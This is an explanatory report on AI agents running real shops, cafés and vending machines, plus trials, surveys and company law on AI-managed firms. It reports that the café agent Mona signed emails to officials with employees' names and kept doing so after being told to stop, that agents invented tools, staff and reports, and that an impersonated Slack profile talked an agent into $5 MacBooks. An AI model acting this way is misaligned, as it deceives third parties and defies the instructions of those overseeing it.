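By June 2026, the AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office had been running for about a year. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that it had done so well that it became a bit boring, and that he didn't think humans could do much better (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). No human manager has run a matching machine for comparison, so this is an informed opinion, and Petersson's company builds such agents.

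Petersson also thinks the danger to existing firms comes from new companies with almost no people, which is the handover between firms described earlier. He estimated that AI could run a vending business now, a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five. In his experience, agents do better in simpler businesses.

An experiment with about 25 of *Fortune*'s journalists supports that last point. They asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter with instructions to treat a request as officially approved. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

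### A gift shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and can use email and a phone line.

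Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about things like suppliers, prices and work schedules, mostly without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks a human "Board". So Luna handles most daily operations and much of the strategy, while Andon Labs keeps the owner's powers.

Luna made mistakes early on. It ordered too many candles, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions problems with employees' schedules. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

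By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to a report by the news site SFGate, which visited the shop and is quoted by Slashdot. The true loss may be larger. Luna had hired two full-time workers, who at $20 an hour would earn about $35,000 between them in five months, so the $40,000 drop probably doesn't include all of the wages and rent.

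SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a can of Olipop soda, the reporter had to order from Luna by telephone, even though a clerk was standing there. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A human manager could have dropped this system on the first day, but Andon Labs may want customers to talk to Luna because the shop is an experiment.

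The clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Luna was a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But he also said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm the same month, with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona started well. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it arranged electricity and internet contracts and got permits for handling food and for outdoor seating. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

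In its first two weeks the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona had negotiated some unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers so that he could give away free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments are part of the total, they make up 27% of it.

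Purchasing went much worse. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf called the Hall of Shame. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. on a barista's day off. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

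Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the experiment takes up the time of people outside the business who never agreed to take part. Mona, the cafe's AI manager, applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". A firm's accounts leave out most of the time these people lose, so an AI manager can look cheaper than it is.

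By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its budget and sold $5,700 of food and drink (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs blamed set-up costs, which was reasonable after one month, but the café still wasn't profitable six months later. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days Mona's token costs (the developer's charge for the text the model reads and writes) matched or exceeded revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

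If those few customers spend a total of $60 a day, that is less than a fifth of the café's daily average in its first two weeks, when the opening was news. A two-week trial would have made Mona look like a success.

If token costs are also $60 a day, AI management costs about $22,000 a year. That is far more than the few hundred dollars a year that models cost in the simulated coffee market, probably because the manager of a real café gets messages all day. In the lamp shop, where a human manager costs $60,000, an AI manager at that price would have to be 86% as good as the human to compete on cost, since the break-even formula gives (22,000/60,000)^0.15, or 0.86, compared with 71% if it cost $6,000. AI management can therefore be one of the largest costs in a business with few customers.

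### Help from people

Petersson told *Fortune* that these businesses run without human decision-makers, but people had a hand in many of the important decisions.

| Business | What the agent decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Stock, prices, suppliers, replies to customers | Approved purchases, rewrote the instructions, overruled the agent after a false vote |
| Andon Labs' seven machines | The same | Completed each purchase, blocked an unsuitable email, reminded agents to make a profit |
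| Andon Market | Stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | Signed the lease, employed the staff, prompted and carried out a dismissal |
| Andon Café | Suppliers, permits, hiring, orders | Signed the lease, employed the staff, made the coffee |

In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs charged Claudius for physical work but answered its questions for free. Ordinary owners would have to pay for that help or provide it themselves. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spent two hours a week helping an agent, that alone would cost about $6,200 a year.

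Human approval also prevented some of the damage the agents could have done. In 2025 someone copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A person had to complete the purchase, so nobody lost any money. Without that step, one such mistake could have closed the business. The earlier estimates of how often AI-run firms might fail depend on how common these mistakes are.

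### Other people's businesses

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it would let outsiders use Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses. An owner hands a business to agents that work continuously and have access to email, a phone, bank accounts, a web browser and a secure place to run programs. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs said in the announcement, quoted by Slashdot, that it wanted to enable many more experiments than it could run itself.

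This could produce much better evidence, because some owners would need the money and would close a shop that kept losing it. But the results will be useful only if failures are published along with successes.

Skyfall AI's agent, Steve-001, runs three acquired businesses that, unlike the café, already had customers. By November 2026, one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, while another's was 3% below its level at purchase.

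Revenue can grow while profit falls, for example if the agent spends more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Starting revenue matters too, because a business that goes from $1,000 a month to $2,277 has also grown by 127.7%. A business may already have been growing or shrinking when it changed hands. To credit the agent with the change, we would need to know each business's profit, its earlier trend and which decisions its human owners still made.

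### Which mistakes persist

In 2025, the agents' most obvious weakness was that people could talk them into discounts, but this has become less of a problem. Agents that can see what they paid for an item sell fewer things at a loss, and Vendo rejected a forged letter in 2026. It is harder to tell how Luna and Mona would respond to pressure, because most of their customers aren't AI researchers trying to trick them.

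Poor planning has lasted longer. Mona repeated orders, Vendo lost them and Claudius returned to offering discounts, in each case failing to use information the agent once had. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, Mona can no longer take it into account.

One case suggests that more memory would not be enough. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and still had it in storage, but it lost track of the policy, didn't look for it, and kept giving warnings and extra training. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.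 Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Ordinary software, without AI, could prevent some of these failures, for example by counting late arrivals or blocking a second order of napkins. But someone has to write these rules, and the more of them an owner adds, the more the business resembles a rule-based one with an AI system attached.

Agents have also continued to make false statements, though for different reasons. In 2025 they mostly made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. One running on GPT-5 described in detail a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. Another, on a small OpenAI model, invented four members of a pricing team and later a safety inspection report. In 2026 Mona signed emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department with an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told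 it to stop, it did the same with another employee's name. This is more worrying than an invented answer because the false name served the business and the agent repeated the deception against instructions. Newer models still deceive suppliers in simulations, so better models may not solve this.

Agents also overlook laws and physical facts that an experienced manager would know or check. At Anthropic, Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Mona's mistake with the eggs is another example. Each mistake is easy to correct once someone points it out, but agents make new ones when they run a new kind of business.

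These results may understate what the best agents can now do. Luna still ran on Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, although Andon Labs had tested the newer Claude Fable 5 in its vending simulation by June. The 15 businesses launched in November used leading models, but 77 hours is too short to show whether those models forget their own policies after three months.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nearly all of these cases come from one company and its partners, which build or study AI agents and chose the businesses themselves. Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled experiment rather than a commercial venture, and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) suggests that the San Francisco shop has no clear purpose except to market the company. These businesses have faced little market selection, because a shop that loses money can still be worth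 keeping for its publicity and data. The café had less than $5,000 of its budget left in May and was still unprofitable in November, so an owner who depended on its income might well have closed it.

The losses don't show that the agents manage worse than people. New businesses run by people often fail too, and a human manager with the same location and budget might have done as badly. Shops and cafés are also a harder test for cheap management than a simple online shop would be, because they have to pay for staff and rent.

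To compare AI and human managers fairly, researchers could open many small online shops with equal budgets and assign each at random to an AI agent, a paid human manager or a human manager who uses AI. All the managers would have the same choice of suppliers and the same access to technical help. The trial should last at least a year, so that it covers a holiday season and some setbacks, and customers shouldn't know which shops are part of it.

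The experiment would have to be much larger than any so far. If yearly profit varied between similar shops with a standard deviation of $20,000, researchers would need about 64 shops in each of three groups, or 192 in all, to detect an average difference of $10,000. They should subtract token costs and the value of every hour of human help from the profits, and keep shops that close early in the results.

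Petersson's claim about vending machines would be cheaper to test. Each machine could spend three months under an AI manager and three months under a human one, in random order. Comparing each machine with itself would remove most of the effect of location. If the difference in profit between the two periods had a standard deviation of $200, about 35 machines would be enough to detect an average gap of $100.

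## Trials and surveys of human-run firms that use AI

An existing firm that faces an AI-run rival can keep its human manager and give that manager the same AI. In several randomised trials, this kind of help made some owners' businesses more successful but not others'. Surveys of established firms show that many use AI but few use it extensively, and nearly all report no effect on jobs or productivity so far.

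### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had been running the business for a year. A randomly chosen half got free use, through WhatsApp, of an adviser based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a business training guide, which only one owner later mentioned when describing changes to the business.

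The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profits into a single score. On average, the adviser made no clear difference, but its effect differed between strong and weak performers, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had started in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those in the top half may have gained more than 15%.

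Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different suggestions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, weak performers tended to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices and buying more advertising, and this often cost them more than it brought in. Strong performers picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and a cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories.

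If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI advice won't help the managers who need it most, who are also the first to leave when prices fall. It would also raise the break-even level for an AI competing with a strong manager and lower it for one competing with a weak manager. If the Kenyan results were changes in output from the same workers, an AI manager that costs a tenth as much as a human would have to be 81% as good as a strong manager was before getting AI advice, instead of 71%, but only 64% as good as a weak manager was.

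The trial doesn't show that an AI system in charge would have done better than the weak owners. The average owner got nearly two dozen suggestions, and an AI manager would also have had to choose among them. GPT-4 itself suggested the price cuts that hurt their businesses. But it had only the information the owners typed, and an AI manager with access to a shop's sales and costs could check whether a price cut was raising profits. Newer models may also give less generic advice.

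The research review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that AI most strongly encouraged people with no managerial experience to start businesses. Many of the founders it encourages may therefore be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. The review also reports that entrepreneurs who checked AI's evidence and considered other scenarios were less likely to trust it too much.

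### Start-ups with the same AI and different results

The largest recent trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), tested whether firms benefit from being shown where to use AI. It enrolled 515 fast-growing start-ups in a ten-week programme. All of them got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

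| Outcome | Start-ups that studied the cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

One start-up built a system that sorted contracts, checked that bids followed the rules and priced them. The start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring technical staff. But revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical start-up may have gained much less than the average.

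These results weaken the objection that incumbents can use the same AI, because firms with identical tools had very different revenues. They also fit the claim that AI makes it cheaper to start a firm. A start-up that would have sought $100,000 from investors would now seek about $60,000. But human founders still ran these firms, so the trial is evidence about AI-assisted newcomers, not firms run by AI. It also did not test whether an established company, with existing staff and routines, would respond similarly.

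A smaller trial, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), measured planning skills. The 36 students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for the 16 who did not. Higher scores on a plan are weak evidence of higher sales. More useful evidence may come from Uganda, where Anderson and colleagues registered a trial of an AI mentor that helps entrepreneurs in Kampala understand their customers (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, 2026). They plan to track the businesses' performance over several surveys.

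### Doing tasks and making decisions

AI has had nearly the opposite effect on well-defined tasks. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which AI suggested replies to customers and human agents decided what to send. Service became faster and its perceived quality rose. The results suggest the tool can narrow the gap between weak and strong agents. When the best agents used it, they spent longer away from each chat and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

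A customer service agent can often send an AI's suggested reply unchanged, so even a weak agent gets nearly the full benefit. A business owner first has to decide which problem to work on. We therefore can't use results from customer service or writing to predict how well AI would help someone manage a firm.

AI can also do a whole job without a person approving each step. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested Javo, an AI sales agent that talks to shoppers. Across 85 shopping sites, revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no sales agent. Javo did not perform significantly better than human sales staff, but the trial ruled out its performing more than 7% worse. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a human.

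This is good evidence that merely competent AI can be worth using because it is cheap. But selling is only part of running a shop, and a human manager can use Javo as easily as an AI manager can.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because surveys ask different firms different questions. The US Census Bureau asks businesses with employees whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses these data to show an increase from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries picked the technologies their firms used from a list that included robotics and image processing. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a survey by the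 consultancy McKinsey with payment records from the finance company Ramp.

| Figures from | Firms covered | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, using Census Bureau data | US businesses with employees, autumn 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Benaich, on Ramp | US businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
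| Yotzov and colleagues | US firms, November 2025 | Using any technology on the list | 78% |
| Benaich, on McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's figure is the least useful for judging who runs ordinary firms. More than a third of its respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organisation counts as using AI if just one team regularly uses a chatbot. Ramp's records show real spending, but its customers may not be typical. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of all businesses, over twice the Census Bureau's figure.

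Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which uses data released in October, reports that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Small firms would save the most from cheap AI management, but they have been slower to adopt AI of any kind.

None of these figures measures how many firms let AI make decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* provides the closest evidence, from the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2025–26. It reports that 18% of firms used AI, and that 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. So only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. An AI manager that handled prices, purchases, hiring and budgets would probably appear in at least four functions. The share of AI-run firms among employers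 was therefore almost certainly below 8%, and probably far below it, since most firms that use AI widely still have people in charge. This estimate excludes businesses without employees, and an AI-run online shop would most likely be one of those.

The executives themselves used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, according to Yotzov and colleagues, and 28% did not use it at all. This is consistent with executives using AI as an occasional helper. But hours of use could later become a misleading measure of how much they rely on AI, because an executive who had handed over decisions to an AI agent might spend less time with it than one who used it to draft emails.

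### Little effect so far on jobs or productivity

More than 90% of the executives in the four countries said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that AI raised productivity by an average of 0.29% and left employment almost unchanged. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In the UK, they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

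Census Bureau survey results are similar. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no change. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. They also think some gains have not yet shown up in revenue.

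These surveys have two weaknesses as evidence on whether AI could take over the running of firms. Most of the answers date from the winter of 2025–26, before AI agents that could handle a shop's routine work became widely available. The surveys also cover only firms that are still open, so they miss any shop that closed because an AI-run rival undercut it, and Yotzov and colleagues point out that their samples leave out new firms. The surveys are therefore good evidence that existing firms had not handed much over to AI by early 2026, but weak evidence about competition from new firms.

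### Do large gains need new firms?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that the effects are small because existing organisations add AI to their old routines, for example by asking it to proofread a memo (*Tyler Cowen on Why AI Hasn't Changed the World Yet*, Odd Lots podcast, 2025). He thinks large gains will require new organisations built around AI, which he expects to take 20 years or more to transform the economy. He compares today's companies to General Motors, which could not adapt to Toyota's better methods in the 1970s.

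This argument supports both sides. If existing firms can't reorganise, giving their managers AI won't protect them, and newcomers will eventually take their customers. But newcomers take a long time to grow. Even if half of all new American firms were AI-run, those firms would have only about 17% of jobs after 20 years through entry alone. General Motors is still one of the world's largest carmakers half a century later. Toyota was already an established company when it overtook General Motors, so the firms that replace today's incumbents may be established too.

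In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen gives another reason to expect slow change. In some kinds of work, the weakest member of a team determines how much the team achieves, and he thinks humans will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI. Better AI then adds little. But this is also an argument for firms without people, since humans would not limit what they achieve.

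In May 2026 Cowen estimated that 40% to 50% of the US economy, including government, health care and higher education, would adjust to AI very slowly, and that AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 2.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). Slow growth would not rule out AI taking over the management of firms. An AI manager that is no better than the person it replaces mainly saves that person's pay, so AI could take over thousands of shops and add very little to growth.

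BCG is more optimistic about incumbents. It points out that no true AI-only firm exists yet, which gives existing companies time to redesign whole processes around AI agents. It says they could also sell their reputation to AI-only newcomers, for example by guaranteeing that a new insurer will pay its claims. BCG sells advice on such redesigns and gives no data on how often they succeed.

The little evidence there is suggests that rebuilding is harder for old firms. McElheran and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers did worse at first when they adopted AI. At older plants, about a third of the losses came from dropping structured management practices, the same kind of routines that raised output in the Indian textile mills. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, if they survived. So incumbents can benefit if they have enough money to get through the early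 losses. An AI-run rival that cut prices during those years would make the losses harder to survive.

BCG also suggests that an incumbent could set up a separate business around AI and expand it over time. The new business would have the parent company's money and brand without its old routines. This arrangement would fall between the two kinds of handover, because a new AI-run firm would replace a human-run one but the same owners would control both.

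### How customers and employees respond

Customers seem willing to deal with AI when they are shopping. In the trial of Javo, sales rose while returns, cancellations and complaints stayed within limits the researchers had set in advance. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers paid no more for games designed by people than for games designed by AI. BCG expects more resistance in health care and finance, where customers have to trust a firm to keep its promises, but offers no evidence of how many would leave. These studies look at AI that sells or designs things rather than AI that manages a firm, and many customers never find out who manages a shop.

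There is less evidence on employees. A clerk at Andon Market called its AI manager decent but ignored some of its requests, which suggests that staff may tolerate an AI manager without fully accepting its authority. The people who would have to give up power may be a bigger obstacle, since managers in an earlier experiment wanted human oversight even for simple tasks. In the Kenyan trial, however, many owners changed their prices or advertising on the AI's advice, even though four in five of the owners had never used a tool like ChatGPT.

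In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected AI to lower it by 1.2%. If the executives are right, employees who now see AI as harmless may start to resist it once they expect to lose their jobs.

### Where management is changing first

So far, the data suggest that humans will continue to manage firms with help from AI. Existing firms use AI for a few tasks, and no survey shows many of them giving up decisions about prices, hiring or budgets. The first measurable changes in management are at new firms. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-based firms were 25% smaller and the share of managers among their staff was about 15% lower, yet investors valued them about the same. If an ordinary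 start-up has 40 employees, 8 of them managers, a similar AI-based one would have 30, about 5 of them managers.

Those five managers are still people, and the firms may need fewer of them for reasons largely unrelated to AI management. Kim and Koning find that the firms stay small mainly by building AI into the products they sell, and less by using AI tools in their existing work. High valuations also reflect investors' expectations, which may be too optimistic.

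If AI takes over management through new firms, it will probably begin with one-person businesses, because a founder working alone has nobody else to delegate to. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI has led more people to start firms alone, though the most successful new firms still mostly have teams. At large companies, a handover would more likely come from their own managers delegating to AI.

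## Company law, ownership and who keeps control

Company law lets an AI system manage a firm's daily business, but it usually requires a human director above the AI. That director can delegate nearly everything, so how much control people keep over AI-run firms depends mostly on how closely owners and directors watch them.

### What the law requires of directors

The Delaware Code, which governs the many large American companies registered in the state, puts a corporation's business under a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person but allows the others to be companies. In Germany, only natural persons with full legal capacity can sit on a stock corporation's management board. An AI system can't be a director under any of these rules.

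Directors can still agree to follow an AI system. Jain, in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, describes a Hong Kong venture fund that gave a program called VITAL a seat on its board in 2014. VITAL was legally only an adviser, but the fund's managing partner said the fund would not invest without VITAL's support. Jain argues that courts enforce directors' duties under company law by examining a person's state of mind, which they can't do with software.

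Many small firms don't need a board. In the United States, they are often limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners can choose almost any form of management, or businesses that one person owns directly.

### How far a director can delegate

Delaware requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors don't have to run it themselves. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, they can delegate almost all of their authority to committees of directors. They can also leave decisions about prices, purchases and hiring to staff, who can delegate those decisions to an AI agent.

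The directors' main remaining duty is oversight. Since the Caremark decision of 1996, Delaware's courts have expected directors to try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to legal problems, and to act on serious warnings. Shareholders rarely win cases over this duty. A director who read an AI manager's monthly reports and followed up on obvious problems would probably meet the standard, so the law requires little human control.

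The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson want to let companies hire another company to serve as their whole board. British law allowed this until 2006, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). A company that supplied boards to thousands of firms could give much of the work to AI, which would put the nearest human director one step further from each firm's decisions.

### Who pays when an AI agent breaks a contract or a law

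When an AI agent makes a deal for a company, the company generally has to honour it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person has seen the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

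Many regulations work the same way. If Claudius had hired a guard at $10 an hour, the employer would have owed the guard the difference between that and the minimum wage, no matter who or what had set the pay. Liability is harder to establish for offences that depend on fault or intent. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that when an advanced agent causes harm on its own initiative, it may be difficult to prove that any particular person or company was at fault. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator has proposed a law to stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

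A company's owners usually don't have to pay its debts. But a lawyer quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* says a parent company may have to pay for a subsidiary's actions. This depends partly on whether the two companies kept their affairs properly separate and whether the parent could have foreseen what the subsidiary did.

This protection for owners matters more when companies are cheap to create. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank on what would happen if AI systems became legal persons. Owners could split a business into many entities with little money in each, and a fault in a shared model could make all of them cause harm at once.

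Ordinary companies can be used in the same way. Suppose an investor has $1 million in 500 AI-run shops, and one shop causes $50,000 of damage. If a single company owns all the shops, it can pay in full. If each shop is a separate company with $2,000, the victim gets at most $2,000. If a fault in the model makes every shop cause the same damage, the total is $25 million, and the victims get 4% of it under either structure. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive to prevent harm then matters most, but under current rules the developer pays for only a small part of the harm.

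A Missouri bill would make the owner of an AI system responsible for any harm it causes, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. That would help people harmed by a shop's AI system if the shop owns it. But most shops rent a model, so courts would have to decide whether the shop or the developer is the "owner".

### Companies with no people

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 that an AI system could control an LLC with no human members. The founder writes an agreement that commits the LLC to follow the AI system's decisions, and then leaves. The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and go to court. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that under some of them the founder's agreement can override this rule. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that courts would be unlikely to read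 the laws this way.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument but found the result alarming. Companies controlled by software would have their greatest advantage in crime, since nobody can send software to prison. Bans would be hard to enforce because governments often don't know who controls a company, and a company can move its registration to a more permissive place. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two researchers.

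The founder of an ordinary business, though, has little reason to create a company without owners. The founder would give up the profits, and the company would compete no better than one with an owner who never interferes. So competition between these businesses favours inactive owners more than it favours having no owners.

Argentina's government has gone further than most towards allowing companies without people. Current law requires every company to have members who are either people or entities represented by people, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to change this. The bill would let companies do business through AI agents without any employees, as long as they put "Automated" in their names, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

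Human shareholders would be optional under Argentina's plan for AI-run companies, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter. The promoter would have unlimited liability for the obligations the company takes on while it is being formed. That liability would end once the company was registered, and creditors would then mostly have to rely on the company's own assets.

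Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senator Daniel Bensusán objected that nobody would answer for the harm they caused (La Arena 2026, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*). That overstates the problem, because the company itself would be liable, although it couldn't compensate anyone if it had no money.

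Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that a committee took up the bill again in August. It was still not law in late September, when critics quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that Argentina could become a laboratory of impunity. A separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies but includes "human responsibility" in its title.

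### American bans on AI persons and AI directors

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against legal personhood for AI since 2022, according to AI Frontiers, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them. Tennessee's bill passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026)).

These four laws stop AI systems from holding rights of their own, which no American AI system had before. They leave open whether an AI system can run a company that is itself a legal person. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any company, and would void any such appointment. Bills in the Missouri Senate and House contain the same ban.

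The effect of these bills would depend on what counts as a "similar role". If a shopkeeper lets an AI agent control prices and orders without giving it a title, a court has no appointment to cancel. A broad reading could make many automated shops illegal, but under a narrow one the bills would do little more than change job titles.

AI Frontiers argues that broad bans on personhood are premature because an advanced AI system that could own property might also respond to fines. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think personhood for frontier AI would be disastrous and recommend keeping companies under the control of natural persons. Neither proposal would stop a human owner from delegating to AI, so for ordinary shops both matter less than the rules on directors and liability.

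### Banks, lenders, insurers and licences

Practical requirements may keep people involved even where company law doesn't. An American company has to name a responsible individual to get a federal tax number. When a company first opens a bank account, the bank also has to identify someone who controls the company. An AI agent can fill in the forms, as Mona did for its permits in Stockholm, but a person usually has to be the applicant.

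Lenders commonly ask the owner of a small firm to guarantee its loans. An owner who would lose a house if the firm failed has a strong reason to watch its AI manager. Insurers could add a similar incentive by charging more or refusing cover when nobody checks the AI system's decisions. Pharmacies, law firms and many other businesses also need licensed professionals.

These requirements have much less effect on an online shop that needs no loan or licence. The owner may have to provide identification only once, when the shop opens, and may hardly look at the shop after that.

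### Does delegation mean loss of control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI system tries to take it. The economy now serves people partly because they choose what to buy and because firms need them as workers. Workers can strike or refuse to join a harmful industry. If AI systems did the work, these limits on firms would weaken, and people who no longer earned wages would have less to spend.

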